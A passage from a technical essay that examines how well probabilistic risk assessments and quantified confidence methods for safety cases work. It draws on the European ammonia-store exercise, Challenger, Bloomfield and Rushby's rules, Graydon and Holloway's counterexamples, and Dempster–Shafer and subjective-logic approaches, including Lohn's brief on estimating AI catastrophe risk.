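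The models' lower-level estimates agree much better with experience. NRC studies found that the component failure rates in risk assessments were generally consistent with operating data, as expected, since analysts derive the rates from such data. The predicted reliability of safety systems was reasonably consistent with experience for four of the five types examined, and there was too little data on the fifth. Expert judgement in early assessments was too pessimistic about initiating events, giving them higher frequencies than later statistics showed.

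The larger errors probably arise in how analysts combine the components and in what they leave out. WASH-1400 covered the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant only cursorily, and detailed fire models came later. Fukushima's designers planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, although modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible. A wave of about 14 metres caused the accident. Rae and colleagues cite a comparison of hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the incidents those plants later had. The analysts had missed many hazards, especially those arising from management and design.

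### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Another way to test the method is to have several teams assess the same plant. If their answers differ widely, most of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true risk. A European exercise with 11 teams between 1988 and 1990 produced very large differences. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) explains that the exercise could not trace these differences to their causes in enough detail.

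In the follow-up, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven experienced teams analysed a real ammonia store (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams had the same documents, visited the site together, asked its staff questions and agreed on common assumptions. Each then assessed the same 11 accidents, and six calculated frequencies.

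For a break in the arm that connects a truck to the store, the highest estimate was about once in 480 years and the lowest about once in 6.7 million years, a ratio of 14,000. The teams also disagreed about consequences. One team calculated that ammonia from a ruptured ship's tank would thin out to a given concentration at 65 metres, while another calculated ten kilometres.

Many of the causes were mundane. For one pipeline, the length the teams considered ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Only some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was not in use. Teams chose different databases of failure rates, or different numbers from the same database. Careful reporting would have made most of these choices visible but would not have settled which were right.

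Lauridsen and colleagues found much better agreement on the ranking of the accidents by likelihood. All six teams considered the rupture of a truck's tank the least likely. Four ranked a break in the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, but one of the other two ranked it only seventh.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, without calculating how often the failures or the accidents would occur. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the break in the ship's arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. Nobody knows the true order, but a simple count ignores the fact that two barriers that often fail can protect a plant less than one that almost never does.

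### Three claims about the method

Rae and colleagues reviewed the evidence from several of these European exercises and found that estimates of the same frequency commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The largest difference was a factor of a million, which means at least one of those two estimates must be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

They separate three claims that people make for probabilistic risk assessment, often without stating them:

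1. The final number is accurate enough for correct decisions, for example about whether a plant meets a risk target. Rae and colleagues call this claim false, because a method can't be accurate if competent people who apply it to the same plant get such different answers.
2. The method improves safety measurably more than similar analysis without numbers. This is plausible but untested. Practitioners believe that they benefit from quantification, but nobody has compared them with a control group.
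3. The method has some benefit. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but not much of a defence, because the analysis takes a lot of time and money that could go to other safety work.

"False" here applies to the method as people generally practise it. The exercises concerned chemical plants, and the teams could choose their own methods and much of their data. Assessments of nuclear plants might differ less, because shared standards and decades of component records leave analysts fewer choices. But closer agreement would not prove the assessments accurate, since every team could overlook the same hazard, such as a tsunami.

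In 2004, Apostolakis defended the method mostly on the basis of the second claim. He argued that analysts need numbers to prioritize accident scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines, help the people involved communicate, and show where more research is needed. According to Rae and colleagues, he chose not to defend the total risk figure.

The plant example supports him on priorities. If the technician's mistake is really five times rarer than the analysts think, the true accident frequency is only a quarter of their estimate, but the mistake still causes 77% of accidents, and separate calibration visits are still the best improvement. The example also supports him on assumptions, because someone had to write down "one in 10,000", and a colleague can now dispute it. In the ammonia exercise, the ranking of the accidents was also more stable than their frequencies. But a ranking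 can include only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so if the analysts had overlooked the technician's mistake, they would have spent the money on better valves.

Rae and colleagues believe the method probably helps people design safer systems when they use it well, and they note that many of its flaws also affect unquantified assessments. They want analysts to use it mainly to find ways of reducing risk, and to avoid decisions that depend heavily on the final number.

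### What a reviewer should look for

Defenders of the method often blame its failures on bad assessments, so there has to be a way to tell good assessments from bad ones. Rae and colleagues listed possible flaws and sorted them into levels by how badly they undermine an assessment.

| Level | Condition of the assessment | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts got the result | The report does not say where the system's boundary lies |
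| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis outweigh the uncertainty it was meant to measure | The analysts left out human error or software |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors distort the result but probably don't dominate it | The analysts treated dependent failures as independent |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree, because the science is unsettled | The analysts extrapolated from data in a disputed way |

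The highest level is an ideal that no assessment can reach. An assessment belongs to a level only if it has none of the flaws of the levels below. A reviewer therefore starts with the documentation, since debating a failure rate is of little use if the report doesn't say which version of the design it describes. The reviewer also looks for implausible results. An estimate that only just meets its target deserves suspicion, and the Lewis group had already complained of "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters".

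Rae and colleagues compared their list of flaws with nine published reviews of risk assessments, including the Lewis report, to check that the flaws occur in practice. All but two appeared in at least one review, and the researchers had seen the other two in their own work. They call the model a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that assessments at higher levels predict accidents better. Where the model places some flaws is also debatable. False independence is at level 3, where errors should not dominate the result, but it changed the example plant's accident frequency by a factor of 18 and contributed to the figure of 10⁻⁷².

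The reviewer still needs a lot of judgement, since only an expert is likely to notice that two apparently separate systems share a technician. But the model replaces the vague question of whether the assessment is any good with dozens of narrower questions whose answers a second reviewer can check.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. They could not say how likely the seals were to fail. NASA objected to the advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers.

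Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lowest. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. The engineers' figure implies 1.35 expected losses over that many flights, while under management's figure the chance of two or more would be about one in a million.

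NASA management's figure for the risk of a shuttle failure was also a judgement, not the product of a fault tree or a record of failures, so the case does not show that judgement beats calculation. Stating the figure as a probability made it look like a measurement. Feynman pointed to a record that could have corrected it, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about one in 24.

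The engineers could have supported their concern with numbers. On the evening before the launch, the discussion concentrated on the flights with seal damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission later counted all the flights and found that heat had damaged seals on three of the 20 flights at 66 °F (19 °C) or above, and on all four at 63 °F (17 °C) or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 0.3%. The engineers could not have used this count to determine the probability of a disaster near freezing, where no shuttle had flown, but it would have been strong evidence against the view that cold did not matter.

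The National Academy of Sciences evaluated NASA's risk assessment after the accident, and its report is one of the nine reviews that Rae and colleagues used. As Rae and colleagues read it, the Academy found conclusions that lacked the figures they needed, available data left unused, and obviously unrealistic results. It also found that the analysts had left out human, software and organisational causes and had used expert opinion carelessly. Some of these are level 1 flaws, so a reviewer who followed the maturity model would have sent the work back before debating its probabilities.

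## Can confidence in a whole safety argument be calculated?

A fault tree combines the failure probabilities of components into one figure for the whole plant. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to do something similar for arguments. An assessor states a confidence in each piece of evidence, and fixed rules use these figures to calculate confidence in each higher claim, up to the top-level claim.

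The calculations with prior belief started from an assessor who was 90% confident in an argument, and that assessor had to judge the whole argument at once. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports an average of 370 claims, defeaters and pieces of evidence per case across six published cases. Hardly anyone can weigh that many items together, so it is appealing to have people judge the items separately and then calculate confidence in the whole argument.

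In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a set of rules for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument. They hope the results will also help developers compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

### From evidence to a claim

Suppose the developers of the shutdown system have to show that its software contains no unreachable code. This is code that nobody intends to run, such as leftover debugging routines, but that a fault might activate. The developers' evidence is a report that the tests covered the code to a specified level. Coverage is only a fact about the tests, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask the assessor how probable it is that the software contains no unreachable code, given that coverage.

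The step may also need a sideclaim, for example that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program and not on the source code. The confidences multiply, so an assessor who is 80% confident in a subclaim, 90% confident in the sideclaim and 95% confident in the inference is 68.4% confident in the claim (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95).

### Three subclaims, six answers

Steps with several subclaims cause most of the difficulty. The table shows the results of Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. Doubt is one minus confidence, so the doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%.

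| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may depend on each other in any way | One minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of the confidences, each given the earlier subclaims (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
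| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Weighted average (here with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | The largest confidence | 90% |
| Each is an independent line of evidence for the same claim | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt about the claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, although the confidences in the three subclaims are almost the same. Choosing the right rule can therefore matter much more than getting the individual figures right, and an expert has to choose it.

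In an example of the last rule, the developers have tests that give 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code that gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Independence matters more when the evidence is weaker. Two lines of evidence at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but without independence the figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all.

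Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply the result by the assessor's confidence in a sideclaim that the two lines are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak.

But 89.5% is less than the 95% from the tests alone, so by this calculation, adding the code analysis lowers confidence. This happens because the multiplication assigns zero confidence to the case where the two lines overlap. Even if they overlap completely, the tests still support the claim at 95%, by the rule for one line that covers the other. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%, so 89.5% is a valid but very loose minimum.

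The 99.5% can also be too high, even if the two methods are independent. Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident before seeing either result, because the developers are careful. The 95% and the 90% then both include that confidence, and multiplying the doubts counts it twice. The assessor's odds are 4 to 1 before either result, 19 to 1 after the tests alone, and 9 to 1 after the analysis alone. Bayes' rule gives 19 × 9 / 4, or about 43 to 1, which is 97.7%. That leaves a doubt of 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% from multiplying the doubts.

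### What an average over hazards means

The weighted average is meant for arguments that go through a system's hazards one by one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, and multiplying it by the 99% confidence that the list of hazards is complete gives 89.6%.

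The 90.5% average can be read roughly as the chance that the argument is right about whichever hazard turns out to matter. That is reasonable to want to know, but a safety case usually claims that all the hazards are under control, which requires all three subclaims to be true. The chance that they all are is at most 80%, the confidence in the weakest one, and could be as low as 65%.

### When subclaims depend on each other

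Sometimes no simple rule fits, as when the programmers who write the shutdown software and the testers who build the oracle work from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the software and the oracle may be wrong in the same way, and the tests will tend to pass.

A Bayesian network can represent how the parts of a safety argument depend on one another. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is, the software also has a 99% chance of being correct, and the oracle, which judges the test results, has a slightly lower chance. If it isn't, the software has a 50% chance and the oracle almost none. They also specify the chance of passing the tests for each combination of correct or incorrect software and oracle. A program then calculates the remaining probabilities.

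On these inputs, the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing and a 99.5% chance after passing the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the network to show that the tests are poor, since incorrect software would pass them 33% of the time, mainly because of the oracle. When they add a condition that testing can begin only if the developers find the specification easy to test, the figure falls to 13%. They could not have calculated either figure with a rule that only passes confidence upwards.

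However, their published inputs give about 14% and 8%, not the 33% and 13% they report. Changing the probability that incorrect software passes a bad oracle from the table's 30% to 85.7% reproduces the published results to the second decimal place, so somebody probably entered a wrong value in the program. Such an error would matter in a real safety case, though it hardly matters in an illustration whose numbers were, as Bloomfield and Rushby admit, "plucked from the air". A reviewer might well miss it, because the final confidence would be 99.5% with one value and 99.8% with the other.

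Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps with complicated dependencies. Nobody can generate a useful network automatically from the argument, because an argument doesn't record how its subclaims depend on each other. Someone who understands the system has to work that out.

### Twelve proposals and nine counterexamples

Rules like these can look sensible individually and still give absurd results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals from fifteen papers. The two NASA researchers aimed to include as many proposals as they could, using web searches, alerts and reference lists. Five proposals used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate disbelief from lack of knowledge.

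Graydon and Holloway examined proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument and asked whether the results could be a basis for deciding to put a critical system into service. Most of the proposals included a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but only two included data from people.

In one of those two studies, 31 master's students judged steps of an argument on a five-point scale. Their answers typically differed from the method's by 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as their own answers varied when they judged the same step again. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after a presentation, that the method would make assessments more accurate, but none of them is known to have had evidence for that.

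Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce the worked examples and succeeded for ten of the twelve proposals. They changed some of the inputs but kept the original rules and weights wherever they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the method. For nine of the ten, they found a variant with an implausible result. The tenth example was not suited to this kind of test.

One counterexample uses a network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, in which the claim that a system is safe rests on the elimination of two hazards. When Graydon and Holloway set confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis to 99.9%, confidence in safety came out at 89.996%. When they cut the 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower input as 0.01%, but it is 0.1% in the original.) Someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis is unlikely to be 86% confident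 that the system is safe. Confidence stayed high because one of the network's tables, which Zhao and colleagues had themselves called "very arbitrary", made the argument's premises at least 80% likely to be adequate even when the hazard list was incomplete.

Another counterexample applies to the weighted-average proposal, which scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A system has ten hazards. Nine score 2 because there is excellent evidence that they are under control. The tenth scores −1 because the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The ten scores average 1.7, and averaging that with another claim that scores 2 gives the system's safety a score of 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". If the analysts describe the first nine hazards as a single hazard, the score drops to 1.25, although neither the system nor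 the evidence has changed.

A third proposal uses a questionnaire to assess a hazard log. The questions cover whether different people wrote and checked the log, whether their attendance at workshops was recorded, and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. The answers could all still be yes, and the method would then assign very high confidence to their work.

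These cases show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they would fail in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method could still be better on average than the alternatives. They think only experiments or historical studies could establish this, and that the methods' proposers should provide them. That seems fair, since a decision maker is likely to find a figure such as 89.996% more convincing than a reviewer's "fairly confident", even if the figure has no better evidence behind it.

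### Logic first, arithmetic last

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of these counterexamples arise because the methods apply arithmetic to bad arguments. In Assurance 2.0, their stricter form of safety case, assessors work in this order:

1. They check that the argument is logically sound, so that each claim follows from its subclaims and the evidence is good enough to accept every subclaim as true.
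2. They look for defeaters, and resolve them or accept them as negligible residual doubts.
3. Only then do they calculate confidence.

For the system with ten hazards, the assessment would stop before the calculation, because nobody could accept the subclaim about the tenth hazard as true until the developers had dealt with it. The incompetent engineers would presumably count as a defeater. The distrusted hazard list would also fail the logical check, and if somebody calculated anyway, the new rules would multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim. With 90% confidence in the two subclaims about hazards, confidence in safety would be 89.9% for a list trusted at 99.9%, and 0.09% for one trusted at 0.1%.

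This answers the counterexamples as Graydon and Holloway constructed them, but it works because people catch the bad arguments before anyone calculates. Experts have to judge whether an argument is sound and whether a defeater matters, so the calculation depends on the judgement that some of the earlier proposals were meant to improve on.

A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose a system has 20 equally important hazards, and confidence that the developers have dealt with them is 99% for each of 19 hazards and 80% for the last. This argument might well pass the logical check, since Bloomfield and Rushby's own example contains a subclaim at 80%. The average is about 98%, but the chance that the developers have dealt with all 20 hazards is at most 80%. Assessors would notice the low figure if they looked at each hazard separately, as Bloomfield and Rushby want them to, but would miss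 it if they saw only the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about splitting hazards is less convincing. With equal weights, two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in the parts would be lower, just as a tenth of a test campaign supports less confidence than the whole. They are right about test evidence, but if the developers have dealt with a hazard, they have dealt with every part of it, so confidence in each part must be at least 95%. Their own rule of weighting subclaims by risk provides a better answer. If the ten parts share the weight of the original hazard, the average stays at 72.5%.

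### The rules they gave up

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method used the product of confidences and the sum of doubts throughout the argument. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the calculated confidence keeps falling towards the top of the argument and hardly depends on how the argument is built. With 100 independent subclaims at 99% confidence each, the product is 37% and the sum of doubts leaves no confidence. They still use the product for steps in which each subclaim builds on the last, as in their recalculation of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. They also keep both rules as supplementary checks that can draw attention to weak or numerous subclaims.

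A low figure can still be correct, though. If a claim needs all of 100 independent subclaims to be true, and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is 37%. The sum of doubts is also the only rule in the table that guarantees a minimum for that chance, however the subclaims depend on each other. An engineer needs such a guarantee to use a doubt in the worst-case bound x + y − xy, and an average of 98% over the hazards does not provide one.

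### Does calculated confidence predict anything?

Graydon and Holloway proposed three lines of research on methods for calculating confidence. The first would test whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results. The second would test whether a method gives similar results for different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system. The third would test whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents over time.

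Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains no such studies. Its derivations, worked examples with invented numbers and reply to the counterexamples show that the rules are consistent with probability theory under stated assumptions, but not that assessors will choose the right rule and supply good inputs, or that nine out of ten systems given 90% confidence will turn out to be safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby have much more modest aims for their numbers than some earlier proposers did. They want to use them to supplement logical review, compare arguments and guide effort. A developer who asks "what if the oracle is worse than we think?" can learn something from the answer even if all the figures are somewhat inaccurate. But using the figures to compare two arguments requires different assessors to rank them in the same order, and nobody has tested whether they do so with these rules.

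The test against accidents would be especially hard because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Repeatability is much easier to study, since that takes only one argument and a few groups of assessors.

### What practitioners do instead

Engineers who write safety cases have mostly avoided these methods. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All had worked on real cases, most often for cars or defence. Two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript. Their agreement on detailed labels rose from 57% to 97% after they discussed their differences.

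All 19 participants had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively, and one viewed them positively.

The participants named these barriers to assessing confidence, some of which also apply to methods without numbers:

| Barrier | Participants | Example |
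|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 13 | Someone has to choose all the inputs, and managers have to accept the delay |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 | It is hard to know which method suits which case |
| Results that are hard to interpret | 10 | Is 0.82 enough to put a system into service? |
| Subjectivity | 9 | Two assessors may enter quite different numbers |
| Doubt about the assessment itself | 9 | Nobody knows how far to trust the result |
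| Immature methods | 8 | The methods may simply not work |

Some participants thought an unfounded number was worse than none, because people who don't know the method may trust it. Without a number, those people would at least have to look for other grounds for confidence.

The sample was small and came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The opinions also rest on little direct experience. Of the 13 critics, 11 knew about quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system, and another had not heard of them before the interview. Only two people had used such a method. One was positive about it, and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people avoid the methods than of how well the methods work.

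The positive participant found that experts give more useful answers when they correct an arbitrary starting figure than when they produce their own. This may well be easier for the experts, but it also risks anchoring their answers to that figure.

The praise for defeaters was based on more experience. One participant's company had written a safety case for each of several releases of a product. When its engineers first searched systematically for doubts, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This is a single anecdote, but it supports Bloomfield and Rushby's decision to look for defeaters before calculating anything.

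The extra work may be less of an obstacle than the participants feared. Diemert and Weber estimated the effort for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, assuming that software supplies sensible defaults for most steps. A Bayesian network would need 480 decisions and 14 hours, and a Dempster–Shafer method would need 735 decisions and 26 hours. Their own method, Certus, lets assessors state their level of belief in words and would take 13 hours.

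They chose the timings by intuition, allowing five minutes to judge each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision. Thirty seconds seems short for deciding how strongly one claim supports another, but even at ten minutes per decision, the Bayesian network would take about 69 hours, less than two working weeks. That would be little work for a nuclear plant or an aircraft if it produced a figure that people could trust, so the lack of evidence is probably the more serious barrier.

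### One meaning for every link

Better guidance depends partly on deciding what the diagrams mean. Many safety cases use the Goal Structuring Notation, which draws claims and evidence as boxes and support as arrows. The notation doesn't define how confidence in one box should affect confidence in the box it supports, so two assessors can calculate different results from the same diagram and evidence.

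Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a definition for each type of link they cover. It is compositional, which means that the result for a whole argument follows from the results for its parts. They use subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and the three add up to one. After r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

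belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eighteen observations in favour and none against give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A reader given only a single confidence of 90% could not tell whether the other 10% came from bad results or from too few results.

Assessors give each arrow its own two opinions, one on how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and one on how likely it is if the premise is false. They therefore have to state how good each inference is, instead of assuming that good evidence makes a good argument. They also have to decide whether several subclaims must all be true, one is enough, or each separately supports the same claim. Each choice has its own operation, much as in Bloomfield and Rushby's rules.

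Herd and colleagues demonstrate this on a small argument about two hazards with three pieces of evidence. They give each upward inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With perfect evidence, belief in the top-level claim is 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the inferences alone. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. They also assume that a conclusion is false if its premise is false, so distrust in a necessary premise would carry through to the top-level claim, unlike in the network with the hazard list.

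Belief still tends to fall as an argument gets longer, which was one of Bloomfield and Rushby's reasons for giving up their product rule. Several of the operations also require independent evidence, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence often isn't independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. They don't say how assessors should obtain the two opinions needed for every arrow, and larger arguments have more arrows. With a shared definition, researchers could at least test whether different assessors reach similar results. So far, the proposal's only support is a worked example with inputs that Herd and colleagues chose, and Graydon and Holloway had found that kind of support insufficient ten years earlier.

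## What can a safety case claim when no single probability is defensible?

A probability of 50% can reflect good knowledge or none at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair, which came up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin nobody has seen tossed. Many people would put the chance of heads at 50% for both coins, but much evidence supports that figure only for the first.

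Safety decisions can depend on whether a probability comes from testing or from ignorance. Suppose a plant buys two valves from a batch that long testing has shown to be half faulty. A second plant buys two valves from a new supplier about which nobody knows anything. If its engineers treat every fault rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, they also give each valve a 50% chance of being faulty. But the chance that both valves are faulty is 25% at the first plant and 33% at the second, because a high fault rate at the new supplier would affect both valves. The second plant also learns more from testing. If one valve works, the chance that the other is faulty falls to 33% there, but stays at 50% at the first plant.

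A Bayesian can represent this difference with a full distribution over the batch's fault rate. However, the 33% chance of two faulty valves comes from assuming that all fault rates are equally likely, and nobody has any evidence for that. If the supplier's batches were equally likely to be all good or all faulty, the chance would be 50%. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a weaker claim than a full distribution. Some of these methods make a safety case depend less on expert judgement, while others only make the judgement easier to see.

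### Intervals

An interval states a lower and an upper limit for a probability. In the earlier plant example, the shutdown system fails on 0.0006 of demands and the emergency cooling on 0.01. If nobody knows how the two failures are related, the chance that both systems fail lies between zero and 0.0006, since they cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. In general,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

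With one overheating a year, the plant would have at most one accident in about 1,700 years, compared with one in 170,000 years if the failures are independent. This interval reduces the dependence on judgement, because nobody has to guess how often a technician miscalibrates both systems. It is very wide, but it is enough if the plant is allowed one accident in 1,000 years. If the plant is allowed only one in 10,000 years, the safety case needs evidence about shared causes.

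Conservative Bayesian inference works similarly. The assessor states only a partial belief about the shutdown system, which bounds its probability of failure but doesn't give a single value.

Other intervals come directly from an expert. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, note that an analyst who finds one number arbitrary now has to supply two. An interval from 0.2 to 0.5 means that the analyst considers an event more likely than drawing a particular ball from an urn of five and less likely than drawing one from an urn of two, but won't be more specific. In their experience, people need a lot of training to think this way. Where knowledge is poor, they recommend keeping the exact probability and describing the knowledge behind it, adding an interval only if the information comes in a form that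 supports one. An expert's interval shows how unsure the expert is, but the safety case still relies on that expert.

Intervals can also widen as evidence comes in. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports that either it landed heads and a sealed statement is true, or it landed tails and the statement is false. For an observer who knows nothing about the statement, the report changes the probability of heads from 50% to an interval from 0% to 100%. Critics often object to imprecise probabilities for this reason, but Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories also allows people to become less opinionated as they learn more.

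### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

Dempster–Shafer theory reserves part of the total weight for ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a die. Someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the evidence rules out only the two blank faces. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. A person who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, assuming that the unseen faces resemble the others.

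The theory also has rules for combining sources. Suppose two reviewers with independent evidence assess the shutdown system's test oracle. The analyst multiplies each of the first reviewer's weights by each of the second's:

| | Second: sound (0.5) | Second: unsound (0.2) | Second: don't know (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: sound (0.6) | 0.30 sound | 0.12 conflict | 0.18 sound |
| First: unsound (0.1) | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 unsound | 0.03 unsound |
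| First: don't know (0.3) | 0.15 sound | 0.06 unsound | 0.09 don't know |

The products add up to 0.63 for "sound", 0.11 for "unsound", 0.09 for "don't know" and 0.17 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.83 so the total is one again. This gives 0.76 for belief that the oracle is sound, 0.13 for disbelief and 0.11 for ignorance. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance instead, which leaves belief at 0.63 and raises ignorance to 0.26.

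Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources strongly disagree. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, repeat an example by Lotfi Zadeh in which one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and allows 1% for a brain tumour. A second is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict, gives it 100% belief. Yager's rule gives 0.01% to the tumour and 99.99% to ignorance.

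The result is so extreme because each doctor rules out the other's main diagnosis. If each moved one percentage point from the main diagnosis to "don't know", Dempster's rule would give the tumour only 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion 49% each. Analysts can avoid such results by allowing for unreliable sources, but someone has to judge how unreliable the sources are, and a change of one percentage point in that judgement can completely change the answer.

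Lohn applies the theory to catastrophes caused by AI, where ignorance matters more than chance. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. In an earlier study, sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both could have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics were also 49.95% certain that none would happen and the concerned group only 0.15% certain. They would then have disagreed only about the case against a catastrophe. Nobody had asked either group how strong it thought the evidence was on each side, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different beliefs.

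In another of the brief's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. The combined result depends heavily on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |

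If the experts had merely read the same articles, Lohn would use a kind of average, which is about 17% when neither expert admits any ignorance. The 4.2% also depends on an unstated assumption, since Bayes' rule gives that figure if both experts started from 50% and independent evidence then lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. If both had started from 10% and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be 28%.

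These numbers are illustrations, and the brief includes no trial of the extra questions with real experts. Lohn accepts that belief is as hard to elicit as probability, and that experts may be worse at stating it because they have had less practice. The extra questions could well achieve the main aim, which is to communicate risk better, but they require more judgements from experts.

Degrees of belief in Dempster-Shafer theory are also harder to interpret than probabilities. A probability of 0.6 can be understood as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 60% of the balls are red. Shafer compares a belief of 0.6 to the word of a witness who has a 60% chance of being reliable, but Flage and colleagues still want a clearer interpretation. Poor estimates are also harder to detect, because almost any record of outcomes is compatible with a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.9.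 Several of the methods for which Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples use this theory or a related one.

### Updating an opinion during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes a way to update a safety case while the system is running. It uses subjective logic, which likewise separates disbelief from uncertainty. The example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then increase the uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

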